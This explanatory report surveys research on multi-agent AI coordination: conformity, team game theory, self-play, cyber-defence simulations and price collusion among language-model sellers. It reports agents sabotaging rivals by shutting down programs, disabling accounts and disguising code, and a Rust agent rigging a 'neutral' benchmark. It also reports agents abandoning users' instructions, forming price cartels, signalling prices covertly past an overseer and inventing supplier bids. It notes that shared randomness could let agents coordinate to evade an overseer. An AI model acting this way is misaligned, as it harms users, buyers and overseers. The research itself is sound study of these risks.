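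A second experiment tested whether groups could use information that only one member had. In these "hidden profile" tasks, four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have decided the vote for the better one.

Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. If four agents each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so the difficulty of the decisions does not explain the groups' failures.

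Preventing the agents from communicating would not fix this failure. They would still tend to vote for the worse option, because they would rely on the same misleading facts. Discussion is supposed to correct such correlated errors, but in most groups it didn't. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who often don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the group seems to agree. Its figures don't show which of these was more common among the agents.

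Conformity can also make agents wrongly answer questions they would otherwise get right. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments from the 1950s. The models answered simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when alone. When the prompt said that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, especially if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots". Since the models made no errors alone, the errors must come from what they were told about others.

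### What the simple tasks leave out

De Marzo accepts that the letter experiment has little in common with real work. He described the set-up to Dolan as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that real cooperation would also require agents to divide up work, understand what others know and resist a majority that is wrong.

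De Marzo argues that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. The naming game supports him, since its agents had rewards and memory and agreed quickly, but they were rewarded for matching. In the two-road game, agents did best by avoiding the majority, and GPT agents crowded onto one road. In the market experiment, the payoffs did not lead GPT-5 agents to a common forecast. Rewards therefore seem to help agents coordinate when following others is already the best choice.

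Each of the other experiments answers part of the objection, but none answers all of it. The Asch and hidden-profile tasks have right answers, but the agents' decisions have no real consequences. Agents in the naming game have memory, but Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on particular models, prompts and words, and that they paired agents at random. They suggest placing the agents in realistic social networks, where each would meet only some of the others. Different conventions might then survive in different parts of the network.

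The groups in the letter, naming and market experiments also consisted of copies of a single model. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

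## Teams against teams, and agents with incompatible goals

In the naming game, both agents could choose any letter as long as they chose the same one, and they had no opponent. Adding an opponent makes the task harder because the agents must match each other without becoming predictable to the opponent.

Game theorists study this problem in adversarial team games, where a team faces an opponent that loses whatever the team gains. Suppose two agents must send data over the same link, either A or B, while an opponent guards one of the links. The team scores 1 if both agents choose the unguarded link and 0 otherwise. If both agents always choose A and the opponent knows this, it will guard A and the team will always score 0.

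### A coin the opponent cannot see

Now suppose the agents choose independently, the first picking A with probability p and the second with probability q. The team succeeds with probability pq if the opponent guards B, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if it guards A. The product of these two chances is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can be more than ¼, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller chance is at most ¼. The agents can guarantee ¼ if each tosses its own fair coin.

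If both agents look at the same coin, they can guarantee a ½ chance of success, because they always choose the same link and the opponent guesses it correctly half the time. With separate coins, they also fail whenever the coins differ. The shared coin must stay hidden, because an opponent that sees it can guard the right link every time.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies teams without a shared coin. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the teammates randomise independently, using the probabilities that give them the highest guaranteed payoff. According to *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019), the 1997 paper's main result is that the opponent always has a reply that completes a Nash equilibrium. In the example, that reply is to guard each link half the time.

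According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this one, but others can be much worse. For example, if both agents choose A and the opponent guards A, the team scores 0. Neither agent can improve the score by moving to B alone, because the two would then be on different links.

Without a shared coin, it also matters which side commits first. In a zero-sum game between two single players, neither side loses anything by announcing its mixed strategy in advance. In the link example, a team without a shared coin gets ¼ if it announces its probabilities first, but ½ if the opponent does, because both agents can then choose A. Schulman and Vazirani calculated how large this difference can be when two teams of k players face each other, each player has two actions, and payoffs run from −1 to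 1. The maximum is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)), which is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs and 1.875 for teams of five.

Larger teams can therefore gain more from a shared coin. If five agents must all choose the same unguarded link, they can guarantee success only 1/32 of the time with separate coins, but still half the time with a shared one. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) proved that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, shared randomness can multiply a team's guaranteed payoff by at most m^(k−1), where k is the number of teammates and m is the number of actions each has. The average gain was much smaller, only about 15% in randomly generated games with two teammates and many actions. A shared coin helps most when few combinations of actions succeed, as in the link example.

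Teammates can use a shared coin without communicating during the game by tossing it many times beforehand and each keeping a copy of the results. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) describes a "coordination device" that draws a joint plan just before play and gives each teammate its part. The team then acts like a single player with a mixed strategy, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains. The same method would help agents that wanted to evade an overseer, and cutting the communication network once play has begun would not prevent it.

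Copies of one language model may make the same choice without agreeing on it or sharing a coin flip, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. But an opponent with access to the same model could predict such a choice, so teammates can't rely on their similarity to keep it secret.

### Self-play and hide-and-seek

The link game is small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, developers often use self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The opponents improve as the agents do, which keeps the game challenging.

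The best-known team example is a game of hide-and-seek from 2019. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, every hider earned 1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if any was visible, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for using objects, but they learned to do so in six stages:

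1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After about 100 million, seekers used ramps to get into the shelters.
4. After about 110 million, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After about 380 million, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
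6. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth relied on a flaw in the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it could move both itself and the box. Hiders also exploited the environment, for example by leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes. Self-play rewards any strategy that beats the current opponent, whether or not the designers would consider it part of the game.

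Teammates learned to divide the work. For example, each hider often brought its own box to the building site. When hiders had to lock boxes before the seekers could move, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. All the agents used the same neural network, but each acted on its own observations. Agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, but needed more games to do so.

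The score alone didn't show this progress, because in a zero-sum game two teams that both improve can have the same scores as two that have stopped learning. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how often agents moved and locked objects. They also tested the trained agents on five new tasks. The agents did better than untrained ones on three, but not by much, so most of what they had learned was useful only in hide-and-seek.

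Developers still use the method. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking language model alongside a varied group of defenders, and reports that the defenders become more robust than those trained against attackers that do not learn.

### Attackers and defenders in simulated networks

Researchers have also trained teams of agents to defend simulated computer networks. Many use CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition and test environment in which five agents each protect part of a network and lose points when its simulated users can't work. The highest-placed team trained by machine learning came fifth in the competition, behind teams that used hand-written rules, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

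The standard attacker in this environment follows a fixed script. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) replaced it with one they designed by hand to do more damage. The losses of two leading learned defenders rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert. *Trident* (2026) also reports that a trained language-model attacker sharply lowered existing defenders' scores.

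Even with the standard attacker, the scores are hard to interpret. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine to be restored, even if it ignores the order because the agent is still busy. Rice and colleagues found that this deduction made up 41% of KEEP's losses and about four-fifths of the gap between the two defenders. Chance also affects the scores. Two runs of the same defender on the same set of simulated networks could differ by as much as 15 points, while less than 5 points separated the competition's top two teams. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use whose responses come from reinforcement learning.

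In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) set six attackers against five defenders. Both sides could learn through an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selected each side's more successful programs and varied them at random. Each side's best scores were higher and steadier against an opponent that did not learn than when both sides learned.

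A defender's score also falls when the attackers improve, so lower scores don't mean that the agents were worse. The fixed attacker was also a weak test, since even some randomly generated defenders achieved a perfect score against it. Finding out which defenders were better would have required testing them against attackers that neither group had encountered, which the researchers did not do. The experiment also provides little evidence about teamwork, because the agents couldn't send messages and the algorithms weren't designed to encourage cooperation.

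A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to stop earlier ones. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use a method that keeps earlier opponents in play. It starts with a few strategies for each side and repeats three steps:

- Simulate every attacker strategy against every defender strategy to estimate the payoffs.
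- Calculate an equilibrium of the resulting game, in which each side mixes its strategies.
- Train a new best response to each side's mixture, and add it to the other side's collection.

The process stops when neither new strategy does better than the existing mixture. Most of the computation goes into simulating pairs of strategies, since ten strategies per side make 100 pairs. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the pairs that matter most for the equilibrium and predict the rest. In two simulated networks, their method left the least room for either side to gain by changing strategy when very few simulations were allowed. However, they treat each side as a single player, so they don't address the problem of coordinating a team.

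### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested teamwork between language-model agents more directly. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Anthropic compared the group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

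With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the two groups didn't do the same amount of work or search the same code. The table compares them using tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
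| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core code |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | About 5 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found almost thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents, but only three times as many per token. About half of the coordinating agents' findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The last row may understate the coordinating agents' efficiency because it includes the tokens they spent searching elsewhere.

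The comparison doesn't show how much coordination helped. The coordinating agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but they were also free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A fairer test would give 45 isolated agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens. The coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so for now the two methods seem to work best together.

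In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson also interprets the result as roughly equal performance per token. He argues that coordination would matter more in a real attack, where agents may need to combine several findings and act before anyone responds. The search did not test this, because one agent could find a flaw even if another failed to.

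### Building a game together

Agents depend on one another much more when they write a single program. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, and Anthropic measured what fraction of them the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files the agent contributed more to.

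Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never works on the same file as another agent scores 0.

| Models | Merged changes | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents often changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
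| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on the same code.

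The merge rate alone would therefore make Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 look equally good at teamwork. But low code sharing isn't necessarily a fault. Giving agents separate files removes links from the payoff network, much as giving robots separate work areas does, and can be a sensible way to organise a project. Whether it suits a game depends on how well the parts fit together.

Neither measure captures the quality of the result. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference.

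### Three agents and one codebase

*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) points out that treating a team as a single player requires its members to have identical payoffs. The approach therefore doesn't work for copies of one model whose users have given them conflicting instructions.

In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible goals. Each copy had to translate the same server software from Python into a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript, but only one version could run on the server. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

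With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. A test of a single agent would not have shown this behaviour, because the agent would have had no rivals to sabotage.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
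- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, for example to stand down.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Force, passivity and unsettled conflicts together made up the other 2%. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

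The categories describe only how an episode ended, so these results don't show that more capable models use force less often. Mythos agents often locked their rivals out before resolving the conflict more constructively. In some episodes counted as truces, one agent had already won by force and later restored the others' access.

The skills that help an agent finish its task also help it defeat a rival. Such an agent can find a way to lock others out and do it before anyone has discussed the problem. But to resolve the conflict, the agent has to consider that its rivals may be following different instructions, and it has to be willing to stop. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals.

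Using three copies of one model may also have made the results more extreme than using three different models would have. A truce requires all three agents to agree. If each is willing 80% of the time and they decide independently, all three are willing only 51% of the time. If they always decide alike, all three are willing 80% of the time. Identical agents may therefore reach a truce more often when their model tends to favour one, but they may also all escalate together when it doesn't.

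A truce does not necessarily give users what they want, either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test each language's performance and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other agents gave up on their users' instructions. A random draw visible to all three agents would at least have given each language an equal chance. In many other successful episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which left the decision to the people who had given the instructions.

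Training agents to persist less or cooperate more may not be enough to solve this. Anderson warns that an agent willing to abandon its task for the group's goal is easier to draw into collusion, while one trained to resist exploitation may keep pursuing its task and escalate conflicts. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these effects because the models differed in both capability and training.

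## Collusion between competing sellers

Agents that look for a compromise are less likely to sabotage one another, but their compromise may harm someone outside the group. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents that used Google's Gemini Pro in two games where cooperation has very different effects.

In one game, agents bid for a share of a network's capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose two agents each value the full capacity at 2. At the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but gains 0.9. The agents did lower their bids, and eventually reached the highest total gain for the group. All the network's users were better off, although the operator collected less money.

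In the other game, each agent chose how much to produce, and the payoffs matched those of two sellers with no costs who face a price of 15 minus their total output. Both agents began at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each. One then cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by round five both had settled on 3.75. In the table, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

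| | Each seller's output | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| After five rounds | 3.75 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 28.1 |

By giving way to each other, the sellers gained 6.25 and the buyers lost about 22.

The prompt that Yao and colleagues published for the network game encouraged the agents to cooperate by explaining why lower bids benefit everyone and recommending that they match a cooperative rival and punish one that takes advantage. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium instead.

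### What counts as collusion

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices above the competitive price, which is what they would charge at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. If the products differ, the competitive price is above cost, so a profit margin alone is not evidence of collusion. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' total profit.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) look for both coordination and a price above the competitive level, the two parts of this definition. Sellers can coordinate overtly, by stating an agreement, or tacitly, by signalling only through their prices. Agreements between competitors are illegal, while antitrust law mostly leaves tacit collusion to merger control, as Iacobucci (2024) explains.

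Some researchers define collusion only by its outcome. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that software produces without being designed to collude. The outcome is easier to measure, but this definition can include sellers that do not coordinate.

Sellers can charge similar prices without colluding. Those that pay the same wholesale price, for example, will tend to do so. Researchers can check for this by raising one seller's cost and watching whether the others, whose costs have not changed, still match its price. Sellers may also charge too much because they have not yet learned that a lower price would earn more. To rule this out, researchers can force one seller to cut its price for a round. If its rival responds by cutting its own price, and both later return to the high price,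 the rival's behaviour works as a punishment. A seller that has failed to learn would have no reason to respond this way.

### How patient sellers have to be

Punishment matters because every seller in a cartel has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. At the monopoly price the sellers make a total profit of M per round, or M/n each. A seller that charges a penny less takes almost all of M for one round. The others then punish it by charging the competitive price forever. In this market that price equals cost, so no seller makes a profit.

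The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Charging the high price for ever is worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = M / [n(1 − δ)].

Undercutting is worth M. The sellers can therefore sustain the high price only if M / [n(1 − δ)] is at least M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Each seller's share of the cartel's profit shrinks as the number of sellers grows, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

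In markets where the cheapest seller doesn't take every customer, the same argument gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P),

where C is a seller's profit per round from colluding, D is its profit in the round when it undercuts, and P is its profit during the punishment.

Automated sellers can meet this condition easily. With daily price changes and an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.9999. But they may still fail to collude if they don't notice when a rival cheats. If they take k rounds to notice, the condition for identical products becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. In the games that Yao and colleagues studied, groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see one another's actions, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, which was enough for an agent to calculate its own payoff but didn't show who had cheated.

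Collusion is possible when the condition holds, but it may not happen, because charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. A known final round weakens the threat of punishment, because nobody can punish a price cut made in that round. Sellers who expect price cuts in the last round have nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

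The agents in the quantity game showed both effects. When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625 units, the most profitable reply to the other agent's 3.75, the other raised its output to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent dropped to 2.5. Cooperation weakened near the end of the game but did not break down from the start. One agent produced 4.5 units in round nine, and output reached 5.25 in the final round.

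### Q-learners that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that simple learners can discover such strategies. Two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. Unlike the vans' programs, these kept separate values for each combination of the last round's prices, and the values included future profits. The programs could not send each other messages.

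The pricing programs tested by Calvano and colleagues typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026). When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices.

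This market has since become a standard test. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Under the market's demand formula, a seller earns 0.337 per potential customer if both charge the monopoly price, 0.223 if both charge the competitive price, and at most 0.412 by undercutting the monopoly price. With these profits, the general condition requires a discount factor of only about 0.4.

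Among the critics cited in *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), Abada and Lambin propose that imperfect exploration, not sophisticated punishment, may produce the high prices. Suppose a program tries a low price early on, when its rival's prices are also low, and earns little. If it rarely does so again, its stored value for that price stays too low, and it never learns that undercutting would now be profitable. Den Boer and colleagues, also cited there, argue that Q-learners take too long to collude for the result to matter to real firms.

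The punishment test is evidence that the programs had not merely failed to learn. But the objection about time is strong, since Q-learners need hundreds of thousands or even millions of rounds to learn. Their collusion also tends to break down when a program meets a new rival, because each program has adapted to the partner it trained with (*Sticky Collusion*, 2026).

### Language models in the same market

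Language models do not need this long training. According to Cao and Hu, the GPT-4 agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) came close to the monopoly price within 100 rounds. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with two GPT-5.2 sellers, whose average price over the last 50 of 300 rounds was 1.79. The paper calls this about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

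Slow learning could still explain some results. Keystone, a consultancy, found that OpenAI's o3-mini reached the competitive price after 500 to 700 rounds, while GPT-4o sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. With no competitor, GPT-4o needed 300 to 500 rounds to find the best price, and o3-mini needed about 50. A test with a single seller is a useful control because an agent that cannot find its best price alone may charge the wrong price against a rival for the same reason.

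Language models can also charge less than the competitive price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) measured nine models on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56, while Qwen-2.5 32B scored −1.13 and Llama-3.1 8B scored −2.20. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another, though this comparison used only six runs in total.

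Telling agents not to collude can also push prices too low. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion stopped two patient sellers from colluding, but their average price fell to 1.04, about 29% below the competitive price.

### Sellers that can talk

Messages make it easier for sellers to agree on a price. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where they all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

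The agreements are clear evidence of overt coordination. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because agents that run the same model and have the same costs may choose the same price independently, and competition can lead sellers of identical products to charge the same price. Anthropic gives no price levels for either version and does not report what happened when an agent's price or cost changed. It is therefore unclear how much buyers would have lost.

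Agrawal and colleagues report prices and profits from a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. All the agents in the communication experiment used GPT-4.1. They traded for 30 rounds, and each could trade at most one lot per round. In some sessions the sellers could message one another. In others they also received a "CEO" message demanding high margins, or a warning that an overseer was reading their messages.

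The last column of the table is an estimate, equal to total profit divided by the average profit per lot. At most 150 trades are possible.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and CEO pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
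| Messages, CEO pressure and overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but earned less in total, apparently because they made fewer trades. The difference in profit is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Unlike the simulated customers in most pricing experiments, the buyers here were agents that could hold out for a better offer.

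The study's competitive price of $90 is also a convention. With five buyers and five sellers, every lot can sell at any price between $80 and $100, so an average of $96 doesn't by itself prove collusion. Each seller also had a reason to keep its price high regardless of what the others did, because the CEO message threatened sellers with decommissioning if their margins were too low.

The evidence of coordination comes from another model's ratings of the sellers' reasoning and from the sellers' messages. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers sent symbols such as "↓", which could have meant "lower your price".

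*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* found attempts to fix prices in a similar auction, where three buyers and three sellers could chat for eight rounds. OpenAI's o3 model gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10, and the share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. In many messages, agents clearly proposed minimum prices or taking turns at winning trades. But in others, a buyer and a seller agreed on a price, which is bargaining in an ordinary market. The prompt also told agents that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious.

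### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a year. They buy stock, set prices and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge three dollars for bottled water, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

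Training seems to affect this behaviour. Anderson reports that Anthropic linked the cartels, lies and threats to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and that it made less money.

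Price collusion returned in Claude Fable 5. It was the only model to propose colluding when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* by Andon Labs. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

An agreement in the Arena may not last. In a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. The discount-factor condition describes this temptation to undercut. Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 but also invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*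 (2026), so its profit doesn't measure how much it gained from the cartels.

These models come from three companies, so agents do not have to run on the same model to propose a cartel. Differences in model size do not reliably prevent collusion either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a larger model sometimes set a high price and a smaller one followed. *Sticky Collusion* cites evidence that adding more sellers generally reduces collusion between language models, though not every additional seller does so.

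### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah prove that "domination-avoiding" learners will end up at the competitive price. In the long run, these learners almost never use an empirically dominated action, meaning one for which some other action would have earned more in almost every past round. This large class includes multiplicative weights, the rule from the routing examples.

In the standard pricing market, suppose neither seller can charge more than 2.10. If its rival charges 2.10, a seller earns the most by charging about 1.72, and if the rival charges less, the seller's best price is lower. Any price above 1.72 therefore earns less than a price of 1.72 would, whatever the rival does, and both sellers learn to avoid it. Once neither charges more than 1.72, the same reasoning rules out prices above 1.58, then 1.52, then 1.49, and eventually all prices above 1.47. A similar process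 eliminates prices that are too low.

The result for markets has several conditions:

- There are two sellers with equal costs and products of equal quality, and customers respond to prices according to the standard demand formula.
- Sellers choose from a finite list of prices that extends to both sides of the competitive price or includes it.
- Both sellers are domination-avoiding learners.
- The market runs long enough. The proof covers the limit as the number of rounds grows and doesn't say how soon prices will fall.

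Low regret alone doesn't prevent collusion. Nisan and Zerah show that two sellers can keep prices arbitrarily high even if neither would have earned more with any single fixed price. In their example, customers have to buy from one of the two sellers, who usually charge the same high price and occasionally both charge an enormous one. A stricter standard does rule out collusion. It requires that, for each price a seller used, the seller would not have earned more by using some other price on those occasions.

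The proof does not contradict the results of Calvano and colleagues, because their Q-learners take future profits into account. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so keep its price even when another would earn more in the current round. A domination-avoiding learner can't do this. Remembering past prices makes no difference unless the learner also plans ahead.

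Language-model sellers can also plan ahead, and most of these experiments asked them to maximise profit over a whole session, so the proof gives no assurance about them. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents behaved as the proof would suggest, but an operator who wants long-run profit has little reason to give that instruction.

### Two sellers with one adviser

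In Cao and Hu's model, prices can be high without any threat of punishment. Two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and always follow its advice. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one example that fits the model's assumptions, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5.

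The language model tends to prefer one price, and each recommendation matches its preference with probability ρ, the "output fidelity". From time to time, its developer retrains it on the sellers' results. If high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, retraining strengthens the model's tendency towards the high price.

Suppose the model is equally likely to prefer either price, and ρ is 0.9. When one seller receives a high recommendation, the other also receives one 82% of the time. High recommendations then earn 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 on average, while low ones earn 0.18 × 3.5 + 0.82 × 2 = 2.27. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend high prices more often. If ρ is 0.7, the sellers receive different recommendations more often. High recommendations then earn 2.37 on average and low ones 2.63, so retraining makes the model recommend low prices more often.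 The effect of retraining reverses at a ρ of about 0.79.

Cao and Hu prove that below a critical fidelity, prices always become competitive. Above it, the outcome depends on the model's initial tendency to recommend high prices. The high-price outcome still includes occasional low recommendations, which make it harder to detect. If ρ is 1, the sellers always receive the same advice, and the model eventually always recommends the high price unless it never did so at the start. Companies that set a model's temperature close to zero to get consistent answers may therefore make high prices more likely.

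Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, also makes the outcome more predictable, because chance has less effect on the averages. If the model already leans far enough towards high prices, this makes a return to competition less likely.

The two theories make different assumptions about who learns and what they learn from, so they do not conflict, even though one predicts competitive prices and the other allows high ones.

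| | Nisan and Zerah | Cao and Hu |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Each seller separately | One model that advises both |
| What the learner compares | What each price would have earned against the rival's actual price | Average profits after high and low recommendations |
| What sellers do | Avoid prices that have nearly always done worse | Follow the advice |
| Long-run prices | Competitive | Competitive or high |

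In Cao and Hu's market, a seller advised to charge the high price would earn more by charging the low price, whether its rival charged the high price (3.5 instead of 3) or the low price (2 instead of 1.5). A seller that learned to avoid dominated strategies would stop charging the high price. The shared model doesn't learn this because its data rarely include cases where the two sellers charge different prices, so it attributes to the high price profits that depend on both sellers following the same advice.

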